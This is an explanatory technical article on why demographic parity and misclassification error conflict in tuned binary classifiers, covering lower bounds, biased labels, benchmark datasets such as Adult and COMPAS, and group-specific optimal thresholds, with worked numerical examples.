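# Why demographic parity and misclassification error conflict in a tuned classifier, and what tuning can change

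## What is being tuned, and on which two measures

A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. Most classifiers first use a case's features (recorded facts such as income, age and past debts) to compute a score, which estimates the probability that the case belongs to the positive class, here the applicants who will repay. They then label the case positive if its score is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an applicant who scores 0.62 gets the loan and one who scores 0.48 does not. If the threshold is raised to 0.7, neither gets the loan, though their scores have not changed.

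A training algorithm builds the classifier by adjusting a model until its scores fit the recorded outcomes of past cases. The classifier's users want few mistakes. They may also want it to treat groups such as men and women alike, but there is no agreement on what "alike" means. In *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021) report more than 20 fairness measures in computer science alone. One of the oldest is demographic parity, also called statistical parity, which holds when both groups receive positive labels at the same rate. Past some point, moving a classifier towards demographic parity tends to reduce its accuracy.

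### Error, selection rate and parity gap

$Y$ is the label in the records (1 for positive, 0 for negative), $\hat{Y}$ is the label the classifier predicts, and $G$ is the group. The definitions below follow *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019).

- Misclassification error is $P(\hat{Y} \neq Y)$, the share of all cases in which the predicted label differs from the recorded one. Accuracy is one minus the error.
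- The selection rate of group $g$ is $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=g)$, the share of the group that the classifier labels positive.
- The parity gap is $|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=a) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=b)|$, the absolute difference between two selection rates. Demographic parity means a gap of zero.
- The base rate of group $g$ is $P(Y=1 \mid G=g)$, the share of the group whose recorded label is positive. The difference between two groups' base rates is the base-rate gap.

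Take two invented groups of 100 people each.

| Recorded label | Predicted label | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 40 | 16 |
| positive | negative | 10 | 4 |
| negative | positive | 10 | 16 |
| negative | negative | 40 | 64 |

The classifier misclassifies 20 people in each group, 40 out of 200 in total, so the error is 0.20. It selects 50 of the 100 people in group A and 32 of the 100 in group B, so the parity gap is 0.50 − 0.32 = 0.18. The base rates are 0.50 in group A and 0.20 in group B, so the base-rate gap is 0.30.

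The formula for the parity gap does not use the recorded label $Y$, so a classifier that tossed a fair coin for every applicant would have a gap of about zero even though its error would be about one half. A classifier that matched every recorded label would have zero error but a gap of 0.30 on these 200 people. The two measures therefore need to be read together. Zhao and Gordon proved that no classifier can bring both to zero when base rates differ.

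Two other fairness measures do use the recorded label. Equal opportunity holds when the groups have the same true positive rate, the share of recorded positives that the classifier labels positive. Equalized odds holds when the groups also have the same false positive rate, the share of recorded negatives that it labels positive. In the table the true positive rates are 40/50 and 16/20, both 0.80, and the false positive rates are 10/50 and 16/80, both 0.20. The classifier satisfies both criteria exactly and still has a parity gap of 0.18. The arithmetic behind this is general. A group's selection rate equals

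$$\text{TPR} \times \text{base rate} + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \text{base rate}),$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If two groups share both rates, their parity gap is $|\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}|$ times the base-rate gap, here 0.6 × 0.30. It vanishes only if the base rates are equal or the classifier does no better than chance. A result about equal opportunity or equalized odds therefore cannot stand in for a result about demographic parity.

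Recorded labels may be wrong, and more often for one group than the other. Suppose that 10 of the 16 people in group B whom the classifier "wrongly" labelled positive would have repaid, but a biased process recorded them as bad risks. The true error is then 30 out of 200, or 0.15, while the parity gap stays at 0.18. A measured conflict between parity and low error can therefore come partly from errors in the records. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) describes earlier work that simulated fair labels for the test data and found that fairness and accuracy then rose together. Wrong labels also do harm in training, because the model learns to reproduce them. In experiments for *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), researchers changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative, and changing even 20% of them had a sizable effect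 on the models' fairness. They mainly measured equal opportunity, so the size of the effect on the parity gap may differ.

### Hyperparameters and the data for choosing them

Training sets most of what is inside a model, but someone has to choose certain settings, called hyperparameters, beforehand. A decision tree, for example, sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and its maximum depth is the largest number of questions it can apply to any one case. A tree of depth 1 can divide people into two groups, while a tree of depth 10 can divide them into as many as 1,024. Depth therefore helps control the model's capacity, which is how complicated a pattern it can fit. The number of neurons plays a similar role in a neural network.

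A model with enough capacity will fit chance patterns in its training data as well as real ones, and then do worse on new cases. Regularisation is any setting that limits this, such as a penalty on large weights (the numbers by which a model multiplies its features) or a cap on tree depth. Another common hyperparameter is the learning rate, the size of the steps in which training adjusts a model. Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Bayesian Optimization*, varied settings of these kinds in random forests, gradient-boosted trees (both are large collections of decision trees), neural networks and linear models.

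Tuning means training a model under many hyperparameter settings and choosing among the results. The models are compared on a validation set, which they have not trained on. A third portion of the data, the test set, is held back until the choice is made. It is needed because the best of 100 models on a validation set probably owes some of its lead to chance, which makes its score there too optimistic. The same applies to a model chosen for its small parity gap on the validation set. Perrone and colleagues split each dataset at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation, and reported validation error. Averaging over ten repetitions makes such figures more stable but does not remove the optimistic bias.

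### The Pareto front

With two measures there is often no single best model. Here are five invented ones.

| Model | Error | Parity gap | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.19 | yes |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.12 | yes |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.14 | no, model 2 is better on both |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.05 | yes |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.05 | no, model 4 has the same gap and less error |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of models that no other model dominates, here models 1, 2 and 4. If only these two measures matter, there is no reason to use model 3 or 5. The choice among the other three depends on how much error a person would accept for a smaller gap. A rule can settle it. For example, if the gap may not exceed 0.05, model 4 is the one to use.

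### Two meanings of "trade-off"

Going from model 1 to model 4 cuts the gap from 0.19 to 0.05 and adds three percentage points of error, but this trade-off holds only among the models that were trained. A sixth model with an error of 0.16 and a gap of 0.04 would dominate models 2 to 5 and cut the gap by at least as much while adding only one point of error. The front depends on the search as well as on the data, and more or better tuning can shift it.

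In a stricter sense of the word, a trade-off is a property of the population that no algorithm can escape. Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024), in *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, divide combinations of accuracy and fairness into those a model can reach by learning from the given features, those that would need more data about each case, and those that are impossible because the labels and groups are statistically dependent. Their scheme covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. The border of the first region is the limit curve, which gives the lowest error that any classifier using the given features could reach at each parity gap. Tuning can bring a model closer to that curve but not past it, though better features can move the curve.

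A model can fall short of the limit even after a thorough search, because it learns from a sample and the limit is defined for the whole population. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) show that this shortfall shrinks as the samples grow and that it can affect one group much more than the other. They measure fairness as the difference between the groups' errors, and their main results concern linear prediction of a quantity, so their bounds do not carry over to the parity gap, but the distinction between sample and population does. *FACT* (2020) makes a related distinction for equalized odds on census data, between a front that holds for any model and one that starts from a particular trained classifier and shows more realistically what that classifier can become.

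### Adult, COMPAS and German Credit

Researchers mostly test these ideas on a few public datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 558 articles on fairness from 2014 to mid-2021 and found Adult in 118, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) still uses all three. In the table below, the dataset sizes and the German Credit rates come from Le Quy and colleagues, the Adult base rates from Zhao and Gordon, and the COMPAS rates from *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019).

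| | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive label | income above 50,000 dollars | new arrest within two years | good credit risk |
| Rows (after cleaning) | 48,842 (45,222) | 7,214 (6,172) | 1,000 |
| Groups | men / women | Black / white defendants | men / women; over 25 / 25 or under |
| Base rates | 0.310 / 0.113 | 0.51 / 0.39 | 0.723 / 0.648; 0.728 / 0.579 |
| Base-rate gap | 0.197 | 0.12 | 0.075; 0.149 |
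| Error if everybody gets the commoner label | about 0.25 | about 0.45 | 0.30 |

The classifier in the last row gives everybody the same label. Its parity gap is exactly zero, so no tuned model with a higher error is worth having. On Adult, an ordinary neural network that Zhao and Gordon trained had an error of 0.157 and a gap of 0.189. The same-label classifier's error is about nine points higher, so any useful trade of accuracy for parity has to fall within that range.

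Adult comes from a 1994 survey by the US Census Bureau. Its main weakness is the income cut-off of 50,000 dollars. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, found that this was the 76th percentile of US incomes that year, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Few people in those two groups have a positive label, so a simple model can be right about most of them by nearly always predicting "no". Its accuracy was 92.7% on women and 85% overall. Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with the actual incomes and moved the cut-off between 6,000 and 70,000 dollars. Achieving parity reduced accuracy clearly more near 25,000, which is close to the median income, than near 50,000. Results on Adult may therefore understate how much parity lowers accuracy on other income tasks. They also offer replacements from newer census surveys, including an income task with 1,664,500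 rows.

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. To audit it, the news organisation ProPublica compiled a dataset of people it had scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. A positive label is unwelcome here, so the group with the higher selection rate is worse off. Studies define the groups differently. Perrone and colleagues, for example, compare white defendants with everyone else. Barenstein found that ProPublica had kept 998 rearrested people whom its two-year rule should have excluded. Removing them lowers the overall base rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, and the rates for Black and white defendants to 43% and 30%. The gap between the two groups' base rates hardly changes, but the error of a classifier that labels nobody positive falls from 0.45 to 0.36, so error figures from the two versions are not comparable.

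*It's COMPASlicated*, by Bao, Zhou and colleagues, objects to using such data as a test bed. The label records whether someone was arrested again, not whether they offended again, and arrests depend on where and whom the police patrol. The features are largely counts of earlier arrests, which have the same defect. The race categories are unreliable, and outcomes can be observed only for people the courts did not detain. Nobody has true labels with which to correct these problems, so lower error on COMPAS shows only a better match with arrest records. The data are still usable for the narrow purpose of checking how error against a given label and the parity gap change together when somebody tunes a model.

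German Credit holds 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany granted between 1973 and 1975. It excludes applicants whom the bank refused, and its compilers oversampled bad loans. A more serious problem for comparisons by sex is that, as Fabris and colleagues point out, one code in the relevant column covers both single men and women who are or have been married, so nobody can recover the applicants' sex. Grouping by age is safer, but many studies, including Perrone and colleagues', use the column anyway, and the men's and women's rates in the table contain the same error.

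The dataset is also small. A 30% validation set has 300 rows, about 93 of them with the code for women. If the classifier selects around 70% of each group, sampling noise alone gives the measured parity gap a standard error of nearly 0.06, more than the limit of 0.05 that Perrone and colleagues imposed in some of their experiments. Variation between training runs adds to this noise. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports radically different group error rates among individual models and concludes that choosing between a few of them is unreliable. It measured false positive rates on several datasets, including COMPAS and German Credit, but a selection rate computed from the same few rows may be unreliable for the same reason.

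## Why unequal base rates force errors

A classifier that predicts every recorded label correctly has a parity gap equal to the base-rate gap, so any classifier with a smaller parity gap must make some errors. Zhao and Gordon proved a lower bound on this error that holds for every classifier, whatever its hyperparameters.

### The bound and its proof

Start with a single group $g$ of $n$ people. Let FP be the number of recorded negatives that the classifier labels positive, and FN the number of recorded positives that it labels negative. Each false positive adds one person to the selected and each false negative removes one, so

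$$s_g - b_g = \frac{FP - FN}{n}, \qquad \text{Err}_g = \frac{FP + FN}{n},$$

where $s_g$ is the group's selection rate and $b_g$ its base rate. Since $|FP - FN|$ is never larger than $FP + FN$, the selection rate differs from the base rate by at most the group's error. The difference equals the error when all the mistakes go the same way. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel, so a group can have a selection rate equal to its base rate and still have many wrong labels.

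The rest is the triangle inequality: a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Going from one base rate to the other by way of the two selection rates gives

$$|b_0 - b_1| \le |b_0 - s_0| + |s_0 - s_1| + |s_1 - b_1| \le \text{Err}_0 + |s_0 - s_1| + \text{Err}_1.$$

The middle term is the parity gap. If it may be at most $d$, then

$$\text{Err}_0 + \text{Err}_1 \ge |b_0 - b_1| - d.$$

Under exact parity, $d$ is zero, so the two groups' error rates add up to at least the base-rate gap. At least one group must then have an error rate of at least half that gap.

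If two groups of 100 people have 60 and 40 recorded positives, the perfect classifier has a parity gap of 0.20. Exact parity forces at least 20 errors among the 200 people, an overall error of 0.10. With access to every label, a classifier could reach this minimum by selecting 50 people in each group, rejecting 10 positives in the first and accepting 10 negatives in the second. Selecting 60 in each group also produces 20 errors, all in the second group. Selecting 70 in each produces 40, because both groups then contain false positives. If the permitted gap is 0.10 instead of zero, the minimum falls to 10 errors.

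### A small group can carry all the errors

The bound adds the two groups' error rates without weighting them by group size, while overall error weights them. Suppose the first group has 900 members and the second 100, with the same base rates of 0.60 and 0.40. The classifier again predicts everyone's recorded label except where it must change a prediction to reach parity.

| Selection rate in both groups | Errors in the large group | Errors in the small group | Overall error |
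|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 90 of 900 | 10 of 100 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 180 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 0.18 |

Minimising overall error under a parity constraint leads to the first row. Parity there raises overall error by only two percentage points, but the classifier misclassifies one in five members of the small group and none of the large one. In general, the overall error at gap $d$ is at least the smaller group's share of the population times $(|b_0 - b_1| - d)$, a bound that can be tiny when one group is small.

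The kind of error the small group gets depends on which group has the higher base rate. In the table, the small group has the lower base rate, so it gets 20 false positives, such as loans to people who will not repay. If it had the higher base rate, reaching parity with the fewest errors would mean refusing 20 of its members who would have repaid. A parity constraint can therefore deny loans to qualified members of a minority while barely raising the overall error.

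### How far the bound is from real errors

The bound covers classifiers that use group membership, ignore it or decide partly at random. It is tight, meaning that no larger bound could hold in general. For example, if the label coincides with group membership, the base-rate gap is 1, and giving everybody the same label satisfies parity with an error of 1 in one group and 0 in the other. In the 2022 journal version of the paper, Zhao and Gordon start from the best unconstrained classifier for each group and construct a randomised classifier that satisfies parity with the lowest possible error. With more than two groups the bound has no simple formula, but a linear program can compute it.

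Trained models usually make far more errors than the bound requires. On Adult, where the base-rate gap is 0.197, Zhao and Gordon also trained their neural network alongside an adversary, a second network trained to predict a person's sex from the first one's internal features. Training penalises the first network when the adversary succeeds, and a hyperparameter sets the penalty's weight. The last column below is the base-rate gap minus the parity gap.

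| Penalty weight | Overall error | Parity gap | Sum of the two groups' errors | Lower bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.157 | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.113 | 0.286 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.169 |

From the first row to the third, the bound rises by 0.157, but the summed error rises by only 0.020. The summed error can't fall below the bound, but the bound doesn't estimate how much error parity adds. A model that already misclassifies many people also makes uncertain predictions for many others, and changing those others' labels adds little error. How little depends on where the thresholds lie, which the next section covers. The last row is a bad setting because it adds 0.035 to the overall error and narrows the gap by only 0.004.

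The same results show the effect of group size. Their figures imply that between the first row and the third, the network's error rose from about 0.195 to 0.200 on men and from about 0.080 to 0.095 on women. The women's error grew by nearly a fifth, but the overall error grew by less than one point because men make up two thirds of the data.

When base rates are equal, the bound is zero, but enforcing parity can still increase error. Suppose 30% of each group is positive, and the features identify the positives perfectly in one group and are useless in the other. The most accurate classifier selects 30% of the first group and nobody in the second, so their selection rates differ by 0.30. The way to close this gap with the least added error is to select 30% of the second group at random, which raises that group's error from 0.30 to 0.42.

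The bound also applies only to demographic parity. Zhao, Coston and colleagues point out in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) that a perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds. A better-known impossibility theorem, by Alexandra Chouldechova, concerns a conflict between two other fairness measures. When base rates differ, an imperfect classifier cannot satisfy equalized odds and also have positive and negative labels that are each equally reliable in both groups.

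### When the records are biased against one group

So far, an error has meant a prediction that differs from the recorded label. If those labels are inaccurate for one group, parity may bring a classifier's predictions closer to the true outcomes.

Suppose both groups of 100 really contain 60 positives. The first group's records are correct, but in the second a biased process has recorded 40 of the 60, chosen at random, as negatives. The features identify the 60 positives in each group but don't show which 40 were recorded wrongly.

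| Whom the classifier selects | Parity gap | Errors against the records | Errors against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| the 60 in the first group only | 0.60 | 20 | 60 |
| the 60 in each group | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| nobody | 0 | 80 | 120 |

Ordinary training produces the classifier in the first row, because 40 of the second group's 60 have negative records. Parity rules out that classifier, and the best one left, in the second row, is right about all 200 people. Someone tuning on validation data with the same faulty records would measure an error of 0.10 without parity and 0.20 with it, and would conclude that parity had doubled the error.

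Blum and Stangl (2019) proved a general result of this kind in *Recovering from Biased Data*, though for equal opportunity.

1. Each group has a best possible classifier given the features, and the two classifiers select the same share of their groups.
2. A person's true label differs from that classifier's prediction with probability $\eta$, below one half, independently for each person and equally in both groups. The true base rates are therefore equal.
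3. The advantaged group's training data are sound. The disadvantaged group makes up a share $r$ of the population, and its true positives stay in the data with probability $\beta_{pos}$ and its true negatives with probability $\beta_{neg}$.
4. Each positive from the disadvantaged group that stays in the data gets a negative label with probability $\nu$.

The learner sees only the biased data. Among the classifiers that satisfy equal opportunity on those data, it takes the one with the lowest error on them. With unlimited data, this is the best classifier for the true labels if

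$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_{pos}(1-2\nu) - \eta\beta_{neg}\big] > 0$$

and

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_{neg} - \eta\beta_{pos}(1-2\nu)\big] > 0.$$

If the first inequality holds, the right classifier has a lower error on the biased data than one that labels nobody positive, and if the second holds, it has a lower error than one that labels everybody positive. Both inequalities hold if the disadvantaged group is at most a third of the population and $\eta$ is below 1/4, however severe the bias (short of removing or mislabelling everyone).

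Equal opportunity works here because the bias removes or relabels truly positive examples at random. It affects those the right classifier would select at the same rate as those it would miss, so that classifier's true positive rate stays the same and it still passes the fairness test on the biased data. The constraint also keeps the learner from rejecting the whole disadvantaged group, because it would then have to reject everyone in the advantaged group too, which would cause too many errors.

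A demographic parity constraint can rule out the correct classifier when positives are missing from the training data. In Blum and Stangl's counterexample, half of each group is truly positive and the features predict the true labels perfectly, but the training data omits half of the disadvantaged group's positives. On that data, the correct classifier selects one third of the disadvantaged group and one half of the other group, so it violates parity.

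Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, showed that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient, and they derived a matching pair for demographic parity. Their proof for parity relies on the bias leaving selection rates unchanged. Unequal drop-out breaks that assumption, so their theorem does not overturn the counterexample. Wrong labels alone do not break it, because a selection rate does not depend on labels. Blum and Stangl were therefore too pessimistic in writing off demographic parity for that case as well. With nobody missing from the data, the conditions for demographic parity and for equal opportunity both reduce to

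$$(1-\eta)(1-r\nu) > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The left side is the share of people with positive records among all those whom the right classifier selects. In the example above it is 80 out of 120. Without a constraint, the disadvantaged group would have to exceed one half on its own, with $(1-\eta)(1-\nu) > \tfrac{1}{2}$, but only 20 of the 60 people selected from that group have positive records. Parity thus lets accurate records in one group make up for inaccurate ones in the other, within limits. With groups of equal size, $\eta = 0.2$ and $\nu = 0.8$, the left side is 0.48, which is below $\tfrac{1}{2}$, so the learner under parity makes the fewest errors on the records by selecting nobody.

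Sharma and Deshpande went further for equal opportunity by letting $\eta$ vary from person to person below a fixed ceiling and by covering classifiers that may decline to decide uncertain cases. They also studied learners restricted to a limited class of models, such as shallow trees. For these learners, recovery requires that the best model in the class stay the best when the label probabilities shift slightly, and that the bias be mild enough.

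### Why the conditions are hard to check

The records alone cannot show whether these conditions hold. In the last example, the second group has 60 people of whom a third have positive records, and 40 people who all have negative records. A biased process could have produced these data from 60 people who were all truly positive, in which case the classifier that selects all 60 makes no errors. The records could also be accurate, with each of the 60 having had a one-in-three chance of being positive. Selecting all 60 then makes 40 errors, while selecting none of them would have made 20. The best classifier under parity is the same in both cases, and tuning on these data cannot determine whether parity has removed errors or added them.

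The assumption that true base rates are equal separates the two cases, and it has to come from outside the data. Blum and Stangl accept that this assumption may often be unrealistic, but they point to alleged crimes that are about equally common across groups even though arrest rates differ greatly. Equal base rates in the records do not rule out bias either. In another example, a quarter of the disadvantaged group is truly positive, but two thirds of its negatives are missing and half of its positives carry the wrong label. The two biases offset each other exactly, so a quarter of the remaining records are labelled positive, the same share as in the unbiased group.

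The bias also has to depend only on group and true label. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) makes the same simplification and gives a medical example. A health-care algorithm in the United States predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs. Hospitals and insurers had historically spent less on Black patients with the same needs, so at any given risk level the Black patients were sicker on average. Equalising the selection rates would not be enough to repair this, because the extra places have to go to the patients who are actually ill. The paper also separates two beliefs about what a fair world would look like. One is that both groups have equal base rates. The other is only that people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label. Under the second belief a parity gap can be entirely legitimate, and closing it may move the classifier's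 predictions further from the true labels.

Independent evidence on the true labels would show whether the recorded labels are biased, but researchers seldom collect it. According to *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), papers on fairness measures commonly admit that their labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias. The paper's method for finding bias in human-made labels works only where ground truth is available.

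## The lowest error attainable at each parity gap

The base-rate bound depends only on the groups' base rates, so it is the same for two populations with equal base rates, even if parity adds much more error in one than in the other. The added error also depends on how much information the features give about each person's label. Someone who knew that could calculate the lowest error at every parity gap, which is the limit curve, and write down the classifier that achieves it at each gap.

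Let $\eta$ (eta) be the share of people with a given set of features, including group, whose recorded label is positive. If 70% of the applicants with a certain income, age, debt history and sex repaid, $\eta$ is 0.7 for each of them. A model's score is an estimate of $\eta$. Nobody knows $\eta$ exactly, but the limit curve describes the best possible classifier, so the calculation uses the true values. Errors are still counted against the recorded labels, whether or not those labels are biased.

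### Putting a price on the gap

Labelling someone positive is an error with probability $1-\eta$, and labelling them negative is an error with probability $\eta$. Choosing the positive label over the negative one therefore changes the expected number of errors by $1-2\eta$. This is below zero when $\eta$ is above 1/2, so the most accurate classifier selects exactly the people whose $\eta$ exceeds 1/2.

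Call the group that this classifier selects at the higher rate group 1 and the other one group 0, and let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ be their shares of the population. The signed gap is group 1's selection rate minus group 0's. One way to reduce it is to charge for it, by looking for the classifier that minimises

$$\text{error} + \lambda \times \text{signed gap},$$

where $\lambda$ is the amount of error worth accepting to shrink the gap by one unit.

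Suppose the population has $n$ people. Selecting one more person changes the error by $(1-2\eta)/n$. If that person is in group 1, which has $n\pi_1$ members, the gap rises by $1/(n\pi_1)$. If the person is in group 0, the gap falls by $1/(n\pi_0)$. With $a$ as the group's number, $2a-1$ is $+1$ for group 1 and $-1$ for group 0, so one formula covers both cases. Selecting the person changes the total by

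$$\frac{1}{n}\left[1-2\eta+\frac{(2a-1)\lambda}{\pi_a}\right].$$

No person's term depends on what the classifier does with anybody else. The total is lowest when the classifier selects everyone whose term is negative, which means everyone with

$$\eta > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{(2a-1)\lambda}{2\pi_a}.$$

Each group gets its own threshold. Group 1's lies above 1/2 and group 0's lies below it.

The same rule also gives the lowest error under a limit on the gap. Suppose that at some $\lambda$ its signed gap is exactly $d$. A classifier with a gap of at most $d$ and a lower error would also have a lower total, which is impossible because the rule minimizes the total. As $\lambda$ rises from zero, the two thresholds move apart and the gap shrinks, so one can find the $\lambda$ for a given limit by trying a value, measuring the gap and adjusting.

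Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues showed in 2017 that separate thresholds for each group are best under exact parity, but did not work out their values. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, extended the result to approximate parity. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derived the thresholds for any permitted gap from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful statistical test at a given false-alarm rate. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) restates the rule for log-odds, $\log(\eta/(1-\eta))$, which many neural networks output as their scores. On that scale, thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4 become about 0.41 and −0.41.

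When many people share the same $\eta$, as happens with only a few categorical features, the rule also needs to select at random among people at the threshold. If parity requires 10 more selections and 30 people are exactly at the threshold, the classifier has to pick 10 of them at random.

Other fairness measures lead to other thresholds. According to *Fairness vs Performance* (2026), the best rule for some measures may select people whose $\eta$ lies below a cut-off. When the measures are the parity gap and misclassification error, and the rule can use group membership, it always selects the people with the highest $\eta$ in each group.

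### Why the smaller group's threshold moves further

Each group's threshold shifts by $\lambda/(2\pi_a)$, so the smaller group's threshold moves further. If the groups have 900 and 100 people, the small group is selected less often, and $\lambda$ is 0.08, then the large group's threshold rises from 0.50 to about 0.54 and the small group's falls from 0.50 to 0.10.

Selecting one more person from a group of 100 raises that group's selection rate by a full percentage point, while rejecting one more person from a group of 900 lowers its rate by only a ninth of a point. One change in the small group therefore narrows the parity gap as much as nine changes in the large group, so it is worth making as long as it adds no more than nine times the expected errors of one change in the large group. At the two thresholds, each change adds about 0.8 expected errors in the small group and 0.09 in the large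 one, a ratio of about nine.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, describe a procedure that produces the same thresholds. It starts from the most accurate classifier and ranks every possible decision change by how much it narrows the gap per unit of accuracy lost, which is $1/(n_a|2\eta-1|)$ for a person in a group of $n_a$ people. It then makes the changes in that order until the gap is small enough. One pass suffices, because changing one decision does not alter the ranking of the others. The paper applies the procedure to the ratio of the two selection rates, but it also proves that group thresholds are best for the difference.

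$\lambda$ cannot exceed the smaller group's share of the population. At that value, the smaller group's threshold has reached 0 (or 1, if it is the group with the higher selection rate), so the classifier selects all of its members or none, and the gap has closed. If the small group is 10% of the population, closing the last percentage point of the gap adds at most 0.1 percentage points to overall error. As with the base-rate bound, the small increase in overall error hides a large increase within the small group, whose members may be labeled positive when their chance of being positive is only one in ten.

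### A population with uniform scores

Suppose there are 2,000 people, 1,000 in each group. In group 0, $\eta$ is spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, and in group 1 between 0.2 and 1, so the base rates are 0.4 and 0.6.

With a threshold of 1/2 for everyone, the classifier selects the members of group 0 with probabilities between 0.5 and 0.8, which is 0.3/0.8 or 37.5% of them, and 0.5/0.8 or 62.5% of group 1. The gap of 0.25 is wider than the base-rate gap of 0.20 because the classifier turns moderate differences in probability into yes-or-no decisions.

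In group 0, the rejected 62.5% have an average $\eta$ of 0.25, so a quarter of them have positive labels. The selected 37.5% have an average $\eta$ of 0.65, so 35% of them have negative labels. The group's error is 0.625 × 0.25 + 0.375 × 0.35 = 0.2875. Group 1 is the mirror image, so it has the same error.

With equally sized groups, $\pi_a$ is 1/2 and the thresholds become $0.5-\lambda$ and $0.5+\lambda$. The gap is $0.25-2.5\lambda$, which reaches zero at $\lambda = 0.1$. The thresholds are then 0.4 and 0.6, and the classifier selects half of each group.

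Exact parity changes the decisions for 250 people. In group 0, 125 people with $\eta$ between 0.4 and 0.5 gain a positive label. Each change adds $1-2\eta$ expected errors, which ranges from 0 to 0.2 and averages 0.1. In group 1, 125 people with $\eta$ between 0.5 and 0.6 lose their positive label, which also adds an average of 0.1 expected errors per person. The total is 25 more expected errors among 2,000 people, so the overall error rises from 0.2875 to 0.30.

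For any gap $d$ between 0 and 0.25, the thresholds have to shift by $\lambda = 0.4(0.25-d)$. The share of each group whose decisions change is $\lambda/0.8$, and the average cost per changed decision is $\lambda$. The added error is therefore

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{0.8} = \frac{(0.25-d)^2}{5}.$$

| Gap | Thresholds (group 0 / group 1) | Selection rates | Error | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.375 / 0.625 | 0.2875 | 0 |
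| 0.20 | 0.48 / 0.52 | 0.400 / 0.600 | 0.2880 | 0.0005 |
| 0.125 | 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.4375 / 0.5625 | 0.2906 | 0.0031 |
| 0.05 | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.475 / 0.525 | 0.2955 | 0.0080 |
| 0 | 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.500 / 0.500 | 0.3000 | 0.0125 |

Halving the gap costs a quarter of the full price. Closing the last 0.05 costs 0.0045, which is more than the whole first half.

Moving both thresholds adds fewer errors than moving only one. Lowering only group 0's threshold, to 0.3, would bring its selection rate up to group 1's 62.5%. This also changes 250 decisions, but it adds 50 errors instead of 25 because it reaches people whose $\eta$ is as low as 0.3.

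Under exact parity, the base-rate lower bound on overall error for this population is 0.10, but the lowest attainable error is 0.30. Of that, 0.2875 would remain even without the parity constraint, because the features leave most labels uncertain.

### Why the curve starts flat and steepens

Changing the decision for a person adds $|2\eta-1|$ expected errors, which is 0 at $\eta = 1/2$, 0.2 at $\eta = 0.4$ or $0.6$, and nearly 1 when $\eta$ is close to 0 or 1. Menon and Williamson proved that the total error added by a parity limit is the sum of these amounts over the people whose decisions it changes, as long as the best classifier does not decide at random. The changes that add the least error come first, so the error added per unit of reduction in the gap rises as the gap shrinks. This rate is $\lambda$, which rises from 0 to 0.1 in the uniform population.

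How cheap the early changes are depends on how many people are near 1/2. Let $f_a$ be the density of $\eta$ at 1/2 in group $a$, which is 1.25 for both groups above, and let

$$S = \frac{f_0}{2\pi_0} + \frac{f_1}{2\pi_1}.$$

Reducing the gap by a small amount $g$ then raises the error by about $g^2/(2S)$. If twice as many people were near 1/2, the same reduction would add half as much error. If nobody were near 1/2, the curve would have no flat stretch. In one of Menon and Williamson's illustrations, the features determine every label, so each changed decision adds one error and the curve is a straight line. When they replaced the certain labels with probabilities that rise smoothly, the line became a curve. They drew these curves for a fairness measure closely related to the parity gap.

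For any population, the curve never gets flatter as the gap shrinks, though it can be straight in places. If a separate fair coin toss for each person decides which of two classifiers on the curve to apply, the mixture's error and gap lie halfway between those of the two classifiers. The best classifier with that halfway gap does at least as well, so the curve never rises above a straight line between two of its points. This argument fails for the ratio of selection rates, which some studies use instead of the difference, because mixing two classifiers does not average their ratios.

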